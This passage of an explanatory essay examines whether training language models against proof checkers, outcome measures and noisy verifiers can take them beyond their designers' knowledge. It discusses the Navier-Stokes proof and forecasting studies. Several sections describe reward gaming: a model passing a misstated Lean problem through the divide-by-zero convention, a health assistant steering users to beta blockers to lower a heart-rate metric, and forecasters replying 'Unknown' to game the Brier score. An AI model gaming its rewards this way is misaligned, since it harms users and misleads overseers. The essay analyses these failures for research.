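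AlphaProof learned mathematics by training against a proof checker. It generated a hundred million proofs with a formal proving system, more than people could have marked by hand. Its medal-standard results on competition problems are evidence that this training works, but those problems already had solutions, so the results don't show whether it can find a theorem that nobody knows.

AlphaEvolve, by contrast, produced new answers, but it found them by search. Wei describes it as a very clever form of guess-and-check that has produced several mathematical and operational innovations. He remarks that it can be seen as "overfitting" to a single problem. Overfitting is normally a fault because a model that has memorised its training questions does badly on new ones. But when the goal is a good solution to one unsolved problem, it doesn't matter whether the method carries over to others. AlphaEvolve's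 results therefore count against premise 1 but are little evidence of what the underlying language models learned. Developers could also train a model on the one problem, using a graded reward like the one for the hexagons, and some of the gain would then be in its parameters.

By the summer of 2026, language models were proving research-level theorems. Willison (2026) describes ten results that OpenAI obtained with an internal version of Astra, on problems whose main question, according to the company, had seen no progress for at least a decade. OpenAI said each result cost under $2,000 and published Lean versions of the proofs. Willison notes that the company didn't say how many other problems it had spent $2,000 on without solving them. Those failures would matter a lot in estimating how capable the model is, but they don't affect whether a proof that Lean has accepted is valid.

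### The Navier-Stokes proof

The Navier-Stokes equations describe how fluids move. For about 90 years, mathematicians didn't know whether a three-dimensional flow that starts smooth must stay smooth, or whether it can have a "blowup", in which the speed given by the equations becomes infinite within a finite time. In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute made this one of seven Millennium Prize Problems and offered a million dollars for each. It accepts a proof of any one of four statements. According to Hindustan Times' *Prime-number puzzle & fluid equations*, two of them are that smooth flows last forever, and the other two are that they can break down, possibly with an outside force pushing the fluid.

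On 8 September 2026, OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) announced a proof of breakdown. By the company's account, work began on 1 September, after staff heard rumours that somebody had solved two of the prize problems. They decided to try a new internal model on all the open ones. They ran many copies of it in parallel as agents, which exchanged messages, ran code and read a stored copy of the internet. "We didn't expect it to solve any," the OpenAI researcher Noam Brown said, as quoted in The Pioneer's *OpenAI says its AI has solved the Navier-Stokes Millennium Prize problem* (2026).

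OpenAI asked some groups of agents to prove statements that smooth flows last and others to prove statements that they break down. It didn't have to know which were true, since Lean would accept a valid proof of either kind.

The agents first solved an easier problem. About 100 of them worked for roughly 50 hours and found a blowup in the Euler equations, which are the Navier-Stokes equations without viscosity, the internal friction that smooths a fluid's motion. OpenAI's staff then moved agents over from the other prize problems and gave them the Euler solution. They encouraged the groups to try different approaches, and later used Codex, the company's programming tool, to collect each group's most useful ideas and pass them on. The group that found the proof had about 10,000 agents running at once and finished on 5 September, about 88 hours after the first agents had started. It exchanged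 2.7 million messages and generated about 130 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026) estimated the cost at $6 million to $10 million, based on OpenAI's prices for its best public model.

In the proof, a smooth force acts on a fluid that starts at rest. A vortex forms and spirals inward, becoming longer and thinner. It speeds up without limit as it shrinks, but its total energy stays finite. The hard part was making the fluid's own motion cause the breakdown, because a proof that put in an infinite force would not count.

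A different model, GPT-6 Astra, took a further 17 hours to write and check the Lean version. AlphaEvolve uses its evaluator's scores to guide the search, but OpenAI describes nothing similar here. The agents could run code and may have tested parts of the argument that way, but according to OpenAI, Lean was used only after they had reached their solution.

OpenAI disclosed very little about how it trained the model. It said that training began on 28 August and was still going on, and that it switched the agents to a further trained version during the project. It mentioned neither reinforcement learning nor a verifier. The company may well have used RLVR, since the method is common, but the announcement is no evidence that RLVR produced the proof. Still, a verifier certified a theorem that neither the people who wrote Lean nor the OpenAI staff who chose the problem knew. This refutes premise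 1 for proof checkers.

This result is much weaker evidence against premise 3, the claim that a model can find only answers within reach of human text. Howlett (2026), in *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy*, reports that the proof uses a method called forcing, which the mathematicians Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa had developed. People had supplied an important idea, and the agents, with guidance from OpenAI's staff, used it to reach a result that experts expected somebody to reach before long. Martin Hairer, a mathematician in Lausanne, told NPR that everyone had agreed this would be the next prize problem to be solved.

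### Who deserves the credit

Some of the human work was very recent. Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, had worked on closely related problems for nearly a year, using Codex and Anthropic's model Claude. The night before OpenAI's announcement, they made public a blowup result for the Euler equations with an outside force. Buckmaster alleged that OpenAI had learned of their progress and then used the same method on the full problem. He said he had asked OpenAI whether it trained its model on their Codex sessions, which contained drafts of the project, and had received no answer. He also told NPR that OpenAI had offered to put him on its paper if he dropped Alpöge.

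OpenAI denied using the pair's work. Its mathematician Sébastien Bubeck said that the model had solved the Euler problem by totally different means, although Howlett notes that the Navier-Stokes proof uses a method similar to the pair's. The company acknowledged that the pair's result on the Euler equations with a force came first. It said that none of its researchers or agents had seen the pair's work before publication. At first, it could not rule out that anonymised data from the pair's use of its products had helped improve its models. It later said that an internal investigation had confirmed that Buckmaster's prompts "could not have influenced the system in any way, including through training", Hindustan Times reports. Nobody outside the company appears to have confirmed this.

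If the drafts had reached the model, its contribution would be smaller and the case against premise 3 would be even weaker. The case against premise 1 wouldn't change. By OpenAI's account, the pair had solved the forced Euler problem but not Navier-Stokes at that time, so Lean would still have accepted a theorem that nobody had proved before.

### What mathematicians make of it

Mathematicians who spoke to NPR believe the proof is correct, mainly because the Lean code compiled, but they have learned little from it. The paper is 166 pages long, and Javier Gómez-Serrano of Brown University said it "is not written for humans" and doesn't explain which parts are important and which are routine. He thinks it could advance the field after serious rewriting. James Maynard of Oxford said it had been very difficult to extract any human understanding from it.

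The paper and the Lean code also turned out to differ. In one lemma, the paper bounds a solution and its first $m$ derivatives using $m+4$ derivatives of the input, while the closest result that Bastounis and colleagues found in the Lean code needs $m+5$. The reason is a small difference in method. Both arguments break the input into waves, labelled by $k$, and add up their contributions. Taking $m$ derivatives multiplies the contribution of wave $k$ by at most about $(1+|k|)^m$, solving the equation costs another factor of $(1+|k|)$, and having $m+4$ derivatives of the input to work with divides it by $(1+|k|)^{m+4}$. In total,

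$$(1+|k|)^{m} \cdot (1+|k|) \cdot (1+|k|)^{-(m+4)} = (1+|k|)^{-3},$$

and in two dimensions these terms have a finite sum. The Lean proof uses a series that shrinks with the fourth power instead of the third, and so needs one more derivative. Its lemma is weaker than the paper's, and Lean never checked the stronger one. Elsewhere Bastounis and colleagues found an estimate that the Lean code replaces with a different bound and proves by a different argument.

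They do not claim that the paper is wrong. Hansen thinks the Lean code does contain a solution, and OpenAI has said its models may have produced two distinct proofs, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*. If so, people have hardly read the proof that Lean certified, and the one they are reading still needs ordinary peer review.

The Clay institute said on 11 September that the problem had "apparently been settled" and that its review would be "deliberately unhurried". Its rules require a solution to have been in print for at least two years and to have won general acceptance, and OpenAI has said it doesn't intend to claim the prize. In early December, UA.News' *Clay Institute has not decided on $1m Riemann hypothesis prize*, relaying a BBC report, still said that people had not verified the solution as confidently as a more recent proof of the Riemann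 hypothesis. On 20 November, Buckmaster and Alpöge posted a 79-page paper that claims a blowup with no outside force, a case that OpenAI's proof had left open. They had not yet released a file of numerical data that a key step depends on, so nobody else could fully check the paper.

### People still write the statement

A defender of the ceiling argument could accept all this and still point out, correctly, that people decided what to prove. Charles Fefferman of Princeton wrote the official description of the Navier-Stokes problem, and OpenAI copied its variants into prompts. Stating a question doesn't require knowing its answer, as 90 years of work on this one shows. But the choice of question does limit what a rule verifier can reward. It can reward a model for proving what its designers couldn't prove, or for contradicting something they wrongly believed, but not for noticing that they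 should have asked a different question.

The designers can also fail to write down what they mean. Lean's mathematical library, Mathlib, defines any number divided by zero as zero, which saves a lot of checking that denominators aren't zero. Suppose a designer forgets this and tests whether a model can recognise an impossible equation by asking in Lean for a real number $x$ such that $1/x = 0$, or a proof that there is none. The model can answer $x = 0$, and Lean will accept it. The kernel has checked the proof correctly, but the formal statement doesn't mean what the designer intended. In training, the model would get the full reward for this answer and become more likely to try similar ones.

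Mathematicians have run into the same difficulty with the many open problems that Paul Erdős left. A passage quoted in the Lean community's Zulip chat archive (2026) warns that many of the problem statements are open-ended or easy to misinterpret. An expert still has to read the argument in ordinary language to judge whether a formally verified proof addresses the intended problem.

For a famous problem, people can put enough effort into checking the formal statement to remove most of the doubt about it. In November 2026 Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about how far the prime numbers stray from their average spacing. The proof, which he worked out with Claude, ran to 17 million lines of Lean. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) describes how volunteers checked it in about a day. The statement was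 already in Mathlib, where experts in number theory had vetted it. Dozens of people compiled the code. Others put the statement in a separate file that used only Mathlib, and two independent tools confirmed that Alpöge's theorem matched it exactly. Several proof checkers, written in different programming languages, then accepted the proof. Only vetting the statement required understanding the mathematics.

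Alpöge doesn't fully understand the proof. He chose the approach, but he wrote that Claude then "far outpaced me", and he warned that his summary of the parts Claude had worked out "might make zero sense", according to Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems faster than they can understand why*. Maynard was still 98 or 99% certain that the proof was correct. So people can now be almost sure that a theorem is true when nobody, including the person who released it, can explain why. Frank Calegari, a number theorist in Chicago, wrote that a proof and the understanding of it "are now clearly two quite different things".

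### Whether checking is easier in general

Leike believes that evaluation is easier than generation far beyond mathematics, and in his talk he calls this a general principle. Sports fans can tell who is winning without being able to play that well, and people can choose a phone they like without being able to build one. A programmer may struggle to find a bug in a large program, but can usually confirm it once somebody points to the line and gives an input that triggers it. Leike grants some exceptions, such as encryption, where scrambling a message is much easier than breaking the code. He claims the principle holds for academic research, including AI safety research.

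Critics reply that the principle seems general only because people think of problems that suit it. NP, for example, is by definition the class of problems whose answers are easy to check. Outside NP, checking an answer can be harder than producing one. It is easy to write a program that eventually stops, such as one that prints "hello", but no algorithm can decide for every program whether that program stops.

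One answer is to reject programs whose behaviour is unclear. A customer who wants a program that stops can insist on one that obviously stops, or on a proof that it does. Lean works on the same principle. It checks whether a given proof is valid and rejects everything else, without deciding whether the statement itself is true.

The critics' stronger point is about programs or research papers that somebody has designed to look right. An attacker needs to hide only one flaw, and the checker has to search the whole work to find it. Defenders of Leike's view answer that another person or model can do the searching, and that a flaw is easy to confirm once someone has found it. This has some experimental support. In a study Leike describes, people found more faults in summaries when a language model gave them written criticisms to consider. Juries are a less encouraging example, because they still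 reach wrong verdicts after two lawyers have pointed out the flaws in each other's case. It is also hard to know how often checking fails, because people don't notice the flaws they miss.

However this dispute is resolved, a single sound rule verifier is enough to refute premise 1 as a claim about all verifiers. But the dispute does affect how much of research a rule verifier could cover, and there Leike's claim looks too optimistic. The agents found the Navier-Stokes proof in 88 hours, and mathematicians were still working through the paper weeks later. Checking the proof was faster than finding it only with Lean, and most fields have no equivalent. Even in mathematics, people sometimes have to check a proof by reading it. In October OpenAI said that its model had proved part of another prize problem, on the Yang-Mills theory that underlies much of physics. It has kept the 1,147-page proof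 private while a committee of five physicists decides what to do with it, and the committee wants to be convinced that the proof is correct before releasing it.

Wei's own examples also count against extending the claim to all research, since he writes that many scientific hypotheses are harder to verify than to think of. Testing whether a diet of bison and broccoli is good for people requires feeding it to many people and measuring the results, because no formal rule can determine the answer.

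## Rewards decided by outcomes, and the comparison with expert skill

A designer training a model to recommend diets could have volunteers eat what it proposes. The designer could then measure their blood pressure a year later, having chosen that measurement without knowing the results. Premise 1 of the ceiling argument, that a verifier accepts only what its designers already know to be right, therefore looks as false for outcome verifiers as it was for proof checkers.

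Outcomes are harder to learn from, though. Lean accepts a valid proof every time, but a volunteer on an excellent diet may still have high blood pressure after a stressful year at work. It isn't obvious that a learner can surpass its teachers with such noisy feedback. Human experts are a useful comparison, because much of their skill comes from seeing how things turned out.

### When people learn from outcomes

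*Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), by Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein, examines when a professional's intuition deserves trust. Kahneman had studied errors of judgement while Klein had studied firefighters and others who decide well under pressure, so they expected to disagree, but they mostly agreed. They concluded that skilled intuition needs an environment with regular cues to what will happen next, which they call high validity. People also need enough practice to learn those cues, with quick and unambiguous feedback. Larrick and Feiler's handbook chapter, *Expertise in Decision Making*, describes a consensus since the 1990s that expertise emerges only under conditions that can be specified.

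Kahneman and Klein's most relevant example is a study of nurses in neonatal intensive care. The nurses could detect that an infant was developing a life-threatening infection before blood tests came back positive, but at first they couldn't say how. Researchers went through particular cases with them and identified a range of signs. Some of these had not yet appeared in the nursing or medical literature, and a few were the opposite of the signs of infection in adults. An examiner grading the nurses against the textbooks of the time would have marked some of their best cues wrong.

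Experience alone doesn't produce this kind of skill. Kahneman and Klein cite a 1992 review by James Shanteau, who found expertise in livestock judges, grain inspectors, test pilots, accountants and chess masters. He found poor performance in experienced stockbrokers, court judges, personnel selectors, clinical psychologists and intelligence analysts. Stockbrokers lack reliable cues because traders would already have acted on any public information that could predict a stock's price, and the price would have moved. Intelligence analysts get late, sparse and ambiguous feedback on their long-term judgements. In a long study of political experts, Philip Tetlock found that their long-term forecasts were no better than those of untrained newspaper readers.

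People can learn from an environment even when its outcomes are uncertain. A good poker player loses plenty of hands, but good bets pay off more often than bad ones, and the player sees the result of each bet within minutes.

Prompt feedback can also teach the wrong thing. Kahneman and Klein describe an early 20th-century physician who often sensed that a patient was about to develop typhoid. He checked by feeling the patient's tongue, and he didn't wash his hands between patients. His hunches came true because he was spreading the disease, so an outcome verifier would have scored his predictions highly.

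### What experts can't say, and what coaches can't do

The philosopher Michael Polanyi observed that people know more than they can tell, and the nurses are a clear case. Designers can put only what they can state into an answer key or a list of criteria, so their tacit knowledge is left out. With an outcome verifier, nobody has to state the cues. A model that predicts infections from hospital records and is rewarded according to later blood tests could learn signs that no nurse had ever named, though it couldn't detect a change in a baby's colour that nobody wrote down.

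Similarly, a high-jump coach who never cleared two metres can train an athlete who clears 2.30, because a jump's success depends only on whether the bar stays up. In 1968 Dick Fosbury won Olympic gold by going over backwards, when the standard technique was to go over face down. If judges had scored the jumps on form, they might well have marked him down.

However, a coach teaches as well as judges. She can tell a jumper to start her run-up further back, and that advice is only as good as the coach's understanding of jumping. A jumper who had only the bar would learn whether she had cleared it, but not why. RLVR in its pure form resembles training with only the bar. The comparison with coaching is good evidence that a judge can be a worse performer than the person being judged, but much weaker evidence that a learner can come to outperform the judge using only pass-or-fail results.

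Some coaches judge a performance by understanding it instead of by whether it clears a bar. Kahneman and Klein mention that Bobby Fischer and Garry Kasparov saw patterns on the chessboard that other grandmasters couldn't find themselves, but could recognise as right when someone led them through the idea. A coach with that ability can reward a brilliant move if somebody explains it first. The experts who watched Move 37 had no such explanation and thought it was a mistake.

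### Scoring a forecast

Forecasting is a convenient test of outcome rewards. A person who writes the question "Will Apple launch an iPhone SE on February 19?" doesn't yet know the answer, but by February 20 anyone can look it up.

A forecaster answers with a probability $p$. Let $y$ be 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. The Brier score is the squared error $(p-y)^2$, so lower is better. If the event's true probability is $q$, the expected score is

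$$q(1-p)^2 + (1-q)p^2 = (p-q)^2 + q(1-q).$$

The term $q(1-q)$ comes from chance, and no forecast can reduce it. The term $(p-q)^2$ is zero only when the forecast equals the true probability. Suppose that $q$ is 0.7 but the consensus among experts is 0.5:

| Forecast | Expected Brier score |
|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.37 |
| 0.5 (the consensus) | 0.25 |
| 0.7 (the true probability) | 0.21 |
| 0.9 | 0.25 |
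| 1.0 | 0.30 |

If the same experts judged the forecasts, they would rate 0.5 highest. The Brier score instead rewards a model for moving away from the consensus, as long as it moves in the right direction and not too far.

The score on any one event may favor the worse forecast. Three times in ten the event doesn't happen, and then the forecast of 0.7 scores 0.49, worse than the consensus's 0.25. Xu et al. (2026) point out more generally, in *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction*, that a forecast of 0.7 is calibrated only in aggregate. The better forecast gains 0.04 per event on average, with a standard deviation of 0.18. The average gain reaches twice its standard error only after about 84 independent events like this one.

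Developers can avoid this noise by rewarding a model for agreeing with the price on a prediction market, where people bet on events and the price works as a probability. But a model trained this way loses reward for being right when the market is wrong. Xu et al. describe the choice between outcomes and prices as a tradeoff between variance and bias. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting* (2026) reports an experiment with prices from Polymarket, a large prediction market, in which models with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters all improved and then levelled off in the same range. This plateau is consistent with a ceiling set by the market's prices, but it is not strong evidence for one. The experiment measured cross-entropy with those prices, which would stay above zero even for a model that copied every price exactly, so the plateau may be close to the best score available.

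### Training on what happened

Turtel, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future*, rewarded a model according to actual outcomes. They took 10,000 yes-or-no questions from Polymarket, picked a random date for each while its market was open, and gave a 14-billion-parameter model news headlines from before that date. The model replied with a probability, and its reward was the negative of the Brier score. They trained it on the questions in chronological order and used each only once, because a model can memorize the outcome of a repeated question. In a second experiment, they added about 100,000 questions that a language model had written from news and similar sources.

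These events were over by the time of training, so the researchers could have looked up every answer. The scoring program compared each forecast with a stored outcome, so the outcomes served as an answer key. But the stored answer to the iPhone question did not depend on anyone's opinion about Apple's plans, so a misconception shared by all the researchers would not have corrupted it. *FutureWorld* (2026) describes a system in which nobody knows the answers when the model makes its forecasts. The system generates about 2,000 questions a day, stores the model's forecasts, and updates the model after the events have happened.

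Turtel and colleagues tested their model on 1,265 questions, all with forecast dates after the last outcome in the training set. They also used a language model to find and remove questions whose headlines revealed future information. The last column below shows calibration error, which measures how far stated probabilities differ from how often events happen.

| Forecaster | Brier score | Calibration error |
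|---|---|---|
| Always 50% | 0.250 | |
| The model before training | 0.215 | 0.089 |
| OpenAI's o1 | 0.202 | 0.093 |
| The model after training | 0.190 | 0.062 |
| Polymarket prices | 0.151 | 0.043 |

The trained model in the table learned from the larger set of questions and combined seven forecasts for each test question. It beat o1, which the researchers think was probably ten to a hundred times its size. Training closed about two-fifths of the gap between the original model and the market, which stayed well ahead.

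There is no direct test of whether the model exceeded its designers, because they made no forecasts of their own. They could also have beaten it on average by copying the market price. The best evidence that its forecasts captured something others had missed comes from a simulation in which it bet one share on every question and made a profit of $52 on $433 of bets. Nearly all the profit came from questions that the market put between 40% and 60%, where its bets won 11.8 percentage points more often than the prices implied. Where the market strongly favored one outcome, its bets did no better than chance.

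This result calls for caution because every model in the simulation made a profit, even when it had to bet on every question. Polymarket may have been easy to beat at the time, or the researchers may have allowed too little for fees and price movements, at one cent per share. Still, o1 made $39 under the same rules, so training on outcomes seems to have helped.

Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *AlphaBet*, trained a larger model to find its own evidence by searching dated news articles, reading them and running calculations, then give a forecast on each of several dates before an event. The training set had 1,028 events and 3,965 combinations of event and date, all later than the model's release, so it couldn't have memorised the outcomes. Many questions had more than two possible answers, so the Brier score here adds up the squared errors over all the answers. *Forecast-Dojo* (2026),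 which supplied the questions, notes that spreading the probability evenly over $K$ answers scores $1 - 1/K$. With two answers that is 0.5, double the 0.25 in the table above, so the two sets of scores aren't comparable.

On 230 later events, assigning equal probability to every possible answer scored 0.771, where lower is better. The model scored only slightly better before training, at 0.731, and improved to 0.626 afterwards. The answer it rated most likely was correct 50.5% of the time, up from 41.6%. On a separate benchmark, FutureX, its score fell from 0.612 to 0.528. Ye and colleagues found that the model had become better at both finding evidence and turning it into probabilities.

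### When the algorithm spoils a good reward

Training against a sound outcome verifier can still produce poor forecasts. When Turtel and colleagues trained a model with ordinary GRPO, 39.3% of its forecasts were within ten percentage points of 0% or 100%, and many were exactly 0% or 100%. For example, when asked whether Donald Trump would say "Ukraine" at least twenty times at a press appearance, the model reasoned that this was very unlikely and gave a probability of 0.000.

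Dividing by the standard deviation causes the problem. Suppose an event has a true probability of 0.9, and the model makes two forecasts, 0.9 and 1.0. If the event happens, the forecast of 1.0 scores better by only 0.01. If it doesn't, the forecast of 1.0 scores worse by 0.19. The forecast of 0.9 is better on average, because one loss of 0.19 outweighs nine gains of 0.01. But with two attempts, GRPO gives the better score an advantage of +1 and the worse score −1, however close they are. The forecast of 1.0 then receives +1 nine times for every −1, so training pushes the model towards certainty.

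Without the division, the share of forecasts near 0% or 100% fell to 7.9%. Ye and colleagues prove a version of this result for questions with several answers, where the division can also flatten the forecast or shift probability from one answer to another. According to Premise 2, training leads a model to give what the verifier accepts. Here the Brier score rewarded honest probabilities, but the algorithm with the division trained the model to give more extreme ones.

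### People, markets and machines

Language models began well behind good human forecasters. *ForecastBench* (2024) tested forecasts on questions whose answers nobody yet knew. The median forecast of superforecasters, people with outstanding forecasting records, had a Brier score of 0.076. The median member of the public scored 0.096, and the best model scored 0.130.

By the autumn of 2025 the gap had narrowed a lot. The forecasting company Mantic reports in *Training LLMs to Predict World Events (Guest Post with Mantic)*, published by Thinking Machines in March 2026, that its system beat the combined community forecast and most of the professionals in that season's Metaculus Cup, a large forecasting tournament. The system used ordinary language models with no special training on outcomes, so its success is not evidence about outcome rewards.

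Mantic then trained a model on about 10,000 questions. The model's score rose from 38.6 to 45.8, on a scale where answering 50% every time scores 0 and perfect foresight scores 100. This was marginally above the best general models it was compared with. Without Mantic's background research and forecasting tools, it gained only about 3 points. The test may be flawed, because the training questions ran from August 2024 to December 2025 and the test questions came from the second quarter of 2025. The outcomes used in training could have taught the model something about the period it was tested on. Turtel and colleagues avoided this risk by using test questions that all came after the training questions.

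A mixture of several models beat any single one, and the best mixture gave the trained model 40% of the weight. Mantic attributes this to the trained model being as accurate as the leading models but making different errors. This is some evidence that training on outcomes does more than move a model's forecasts toward the consensus of other models.

However, good forecasts don't require outcome rewards. *Belief-State Management Meets Rubric Rewards for Agentic Forecasting* (2026) describes a model trained on grades from another language model, which is a judgement verifier. The trained model scored 0.160 on 126 Polymarket questions from late August and early September 2026. This score isn't comparable with the 0.151 for market prices in 2025, because the questions were different and may have been easier.

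### Where the comparison with experts breaks down

Kahneman and Klein's conditions also apply fairly well to forecasting models. The models improve on questions where the news contains clues and the outcome is known soon, but a market whose prices already reflect those clues is hard to beat. If nothing available today predicts an event, scoring more forecasts of it won't improve them.

People and models differ greatly in how many trials they learn from. Chess masters need an estimated 10,000 hours of practice, but a child learns to tell dogs from cats without thousands of examples. *DeepSeek-R1* used about 5.3 million scored answers. Forecasting models have used fewer events, from about 1,000 in work by Ye and colleagues to roughly 100,000 in the larger run by Turtel and colleagues. People learn more from each case. A firefighter can ask a colleague why a floor collapsed, and Kahneman and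 Klein suggest that firefighters also learn from fires they have only imagined. A language model has the advantage of being trained on a vast amount of text about the world before anyone scores its first forecast.

People can also ignore feedback. Kahneman once assessed candidates for officer training in the Israeli army. Statistics from the training school showed that the assessments had almost no value, but he still felt that he understood each candidate. In RLVR, the update is calculated from the reward, so a poor score changes the model unless every attempt scored equally badly.

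Neither people nor models reliably carry a skill over to new situations. Kahneman and Klein call human expertise "fractionated". Weather forecasters predict temperature better than hail, and auditors who are good with accounts receivable may be poor at spotting fraud. A fire crew's experience may not prepare them for a skyscraper whose steel has lost its heat shielding. Some experts do notice when a case fits no familiar pattern and slow down, which Kahneman and Klein count as a sign of real expertise. A forecasting model learns to do something similar only indirectly, when training penalizes a more cautious probability less.

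There is some evidence of transfer in models. *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* reports that training on news forecasts also made a model hallucinate less on SimpleQA, a test of factual questions. This suggests that the training brought the model's confidence closer to its accuracy even outside forecasting, but it isn't evidence that a model trained on elections and product launches could predict the course of an illness.

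### Experiments as rewards

Silver and Sutton propose extending grounded rewards to science. They imagine an agent that runs laboratory experiments by itself with a robotic arm, or one that earns reward from measured carbon dioxide levels. No one has yet trained such a system. Their example of a search for stronger materials would take its measurements from a simulator rather than a laboratory. People wrote the simulator's equations, and if those equations overestimate an alloy's strength, a model will earn reward for proposing that alloy, and only breaking a real sample would reveal the mistake.

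A laboratory that made and tested 100 physical samples a day would need about 145 years to score as many answers as *DeepSeek-R1* did. Forecasting needs fewer outcomes, partly because one event can be used to score any number of forecasts. The outcome on February 19 is enough to score all four attempts at the iPhone question, but if a model proposes four alloys, somebody has to make all four.

It should therefore be much cheaper to train a model to predict the results of experiments than to train it to propose them. *GPU Forecasters* (2026) describes training a language model to read a program written for a graphics processor and predict which of eight ranges its speed will fall into. The researchers run the program, measure its speed, and reward the model if it chose the right range. They need a clock and a processor, but they don't need to know what makes the program fast. Running time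 is among the cheapest physical measurements, so success here would be weak evidence about the cost of training on chemistry or medicine.

A model that predicts experiments well could then help choose which ones to run. Any proposal it favoured would still need a real test, since its predictions are least reliable for proposals unlike anything in the training data.

### The designers still choose the measure

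Choosing a good measure is difficult, and a model can excel at the wrong one. Suppose a health assistant is rewarded when a user's resting heart rate falls. Beta blockers lower the heart rate without making anyone fitter, so an assistant that learned to steer users towards them could beat every personal trainer on this measure. The typhoid doctor's predictions succeeded in much the same way.

Forecasting has a milder example. On open-ended questions, where the model must give an answer and a confidence level, it can answer "Unknown" with near-zero confidence and lose very little under the Brier score. *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* (2025) reports that adding a reward for correct answers cut such replies to about 4%. The model then got more questions right than one trained on the Brier score alone, but the two had equal Brier scores on the validation questions, so the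 original measure did not reflect a difference the researchers cared about.

Silver and Sutton suggest letting users correct the measure. A reward function could combine heart rate, sleep and steps, and the user's reported satisfaction could adjust how much each one counts. Someone who still gets out of breath on the stairs would complain, and the weight on heart rate would fall. This should work when people can feel that something has gone wrong, but it would do little about a treatment that feels fine and causes harm ten years later.

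The objection is right about the danger, but premise 1 is still false. The verifier that rewards beta blockers accepts answers its designers never believed were right. In the notation of the ceiling argument, $P$ then contains answers outside $D$, which premise 1 rules out. The assistant has also learned what lowers a heart rate in practice, which its designers may not have known. The designers lack a measure of what they wanted, and that lack will do more harm as models get better at finding shortcuts.

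## What a model learns from a verifier that is sometimes wrong

Premise 2 of the ceiling argument holds that training leads a model to give what the verifier accepts, mistakes included. This fits a health assistant that steers users towards beta blockers because its verifier rewards that advice. That verifier makes the same mistake every time. The premise is wrong about random errors, such as those of a tired examiner who rejects a right answer on Monday but might accept it on Tuesday, because a model can't learn to reproduce a mistake that doesn't repeat. It is more accurate about recurring errors, though a lot depends on whether the model can recognise when the error will occur and whether it ever happens to give the answer that the error rewards.

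### Why random errors average out

Suppose a verifier rejects right answers at rate $a$ and accepts wrong ones at rate $b$, and that chance decides each verdict afresh. A right answer then earns $1-a$ on average and a wrong one earns $b$, so the right answer earns more whenever

$$1 - a > b, \quad \text{that is,} \quad a + b < 1.$$

With $a = 0.3$ and $b = 0.2$, a right answer earns 0.7 and a wrong one 0.2. The same reasoning applies to methods of solving problems. A method that gives the right answer with probability $p$ earns

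$$p(1-a) + (1-p)\,b = b + (1-a-b)\,p,$$

which increases with $p$, so a more reliable method still earns more. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, prove the equivalent result for single answers.

The errors slow training. If a model gets a question right a quarter of the time, GRPO with a perfect verifier gives right answers an advantage of +1.73 and wrong ones −0.58. With the error rates above, the mean reward becomes 0.325 and the standard deviation 0.468. In a large group, a right answer's advantage then averages +0.80 and a wrong one's −0.27. Training still favors right answers, but the average advantages are less than half as large as with a perfect verifier.

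If $a + b$ is greater than 1, wrong answers earn more than right ones. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, ask whether training breaks down abruptly at some critical level of noise. According to Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, *Rate or Fate?* puts the threshold at $a + b = 1$. The model can in principle learn the task perfectly below that threshold, but training collapses above it.

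A model can therefore be right more often than the verifier that trained it. Premise 2 doesn't really describe this case, because a verifier that is partly random doesn't accept a fixed set of answers.

### A key that is wrong in the same way every time

An answer key gives the same verdict on the same answer every time. If 50 entries in a key to 1,000 arithmetic questions are scattered typing errors, such as 54 for 7 × 8, a model that uses the right method on every question scores 950. It can earn the other 50 points only by memorising the wrong entries.

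Now suppose the key's author believes that a 10% rise and a 10% cut cancel out, and all 50 wrong entries come from questions of this type. A £100 coat that goes up by 10% costs £110, and a 10% cut then brings it down to £99, but the key lists £100. Only the author's mistaken answer earns marks on these questions.

The condition $a + b < 1$ has to hold for each type of question that the model can recognise, because the model can learn to treat one type differently from the rest. The overall error rate is still 5%, so $a + b$ looks well below 1 across all the questions together. But on the coat questions, which can be recognised from their wording, $a$ is 1 and the acceptance rate for the mistaken answer is also 1, so the condition fails. A model that learns the author's rule scores 1,000, and it will apply the same rule to new questions about prices.

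Training can reinforce the mistake only if the model produces it. If two of eight attempts give the key's wrong answer of £100, training reinforces them and penalises the six right answers. If all eight give £99, the model learns nothing from the question. A model that reliably answers £99 is therefore fairly safe from this key. Premise 3 says that training can only work with answers the base model already produces, and here that limit protects the model from its designers' mistake. The protection is weakest for popular misconceptions, because they appear many times in the human text a base model is trained on.

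### Clinicians and their formulas

Psychologists studied a simpler version of this problem more than fifty years ago. In *Man Versus Model of Man*, Goldberg (1970) used ratings from 29 clinical psychologists who had each judged how likely 861 patients were to be psychotic rather than neurotic. They based their ratings on each patient's scores on the 11 scales of the MMPI, a personality questionnaire. For each clinician, Goldberg found the weighted sum of the 11 scores that best reproduced the clinician's ratings. He didn't use the patients' diagnoses to choose the weights, so each formula was fitted only to one clinician's opinions.

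Goldberg then compared the clinicians and their formulas with the diagnoses. For 25 of the 29 clinicians (86%), the formula was more accurate than the clinician it imitated. The average correlation with the diagnoses was 0.31 for the formulas and 0.28 for the clinicians. When he fitted each formula to a tenth of the patients and tested it on the rest, the formula was still more accurate in 72% of the comparisons.

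An equation from earlier research explains the difference. It splits a clinician's accuracy $r$ into two parts:

$$r = G R_e R_s + C\sqrt{1-R_e^2}\,\sqrt{1-R_s^2}.$$

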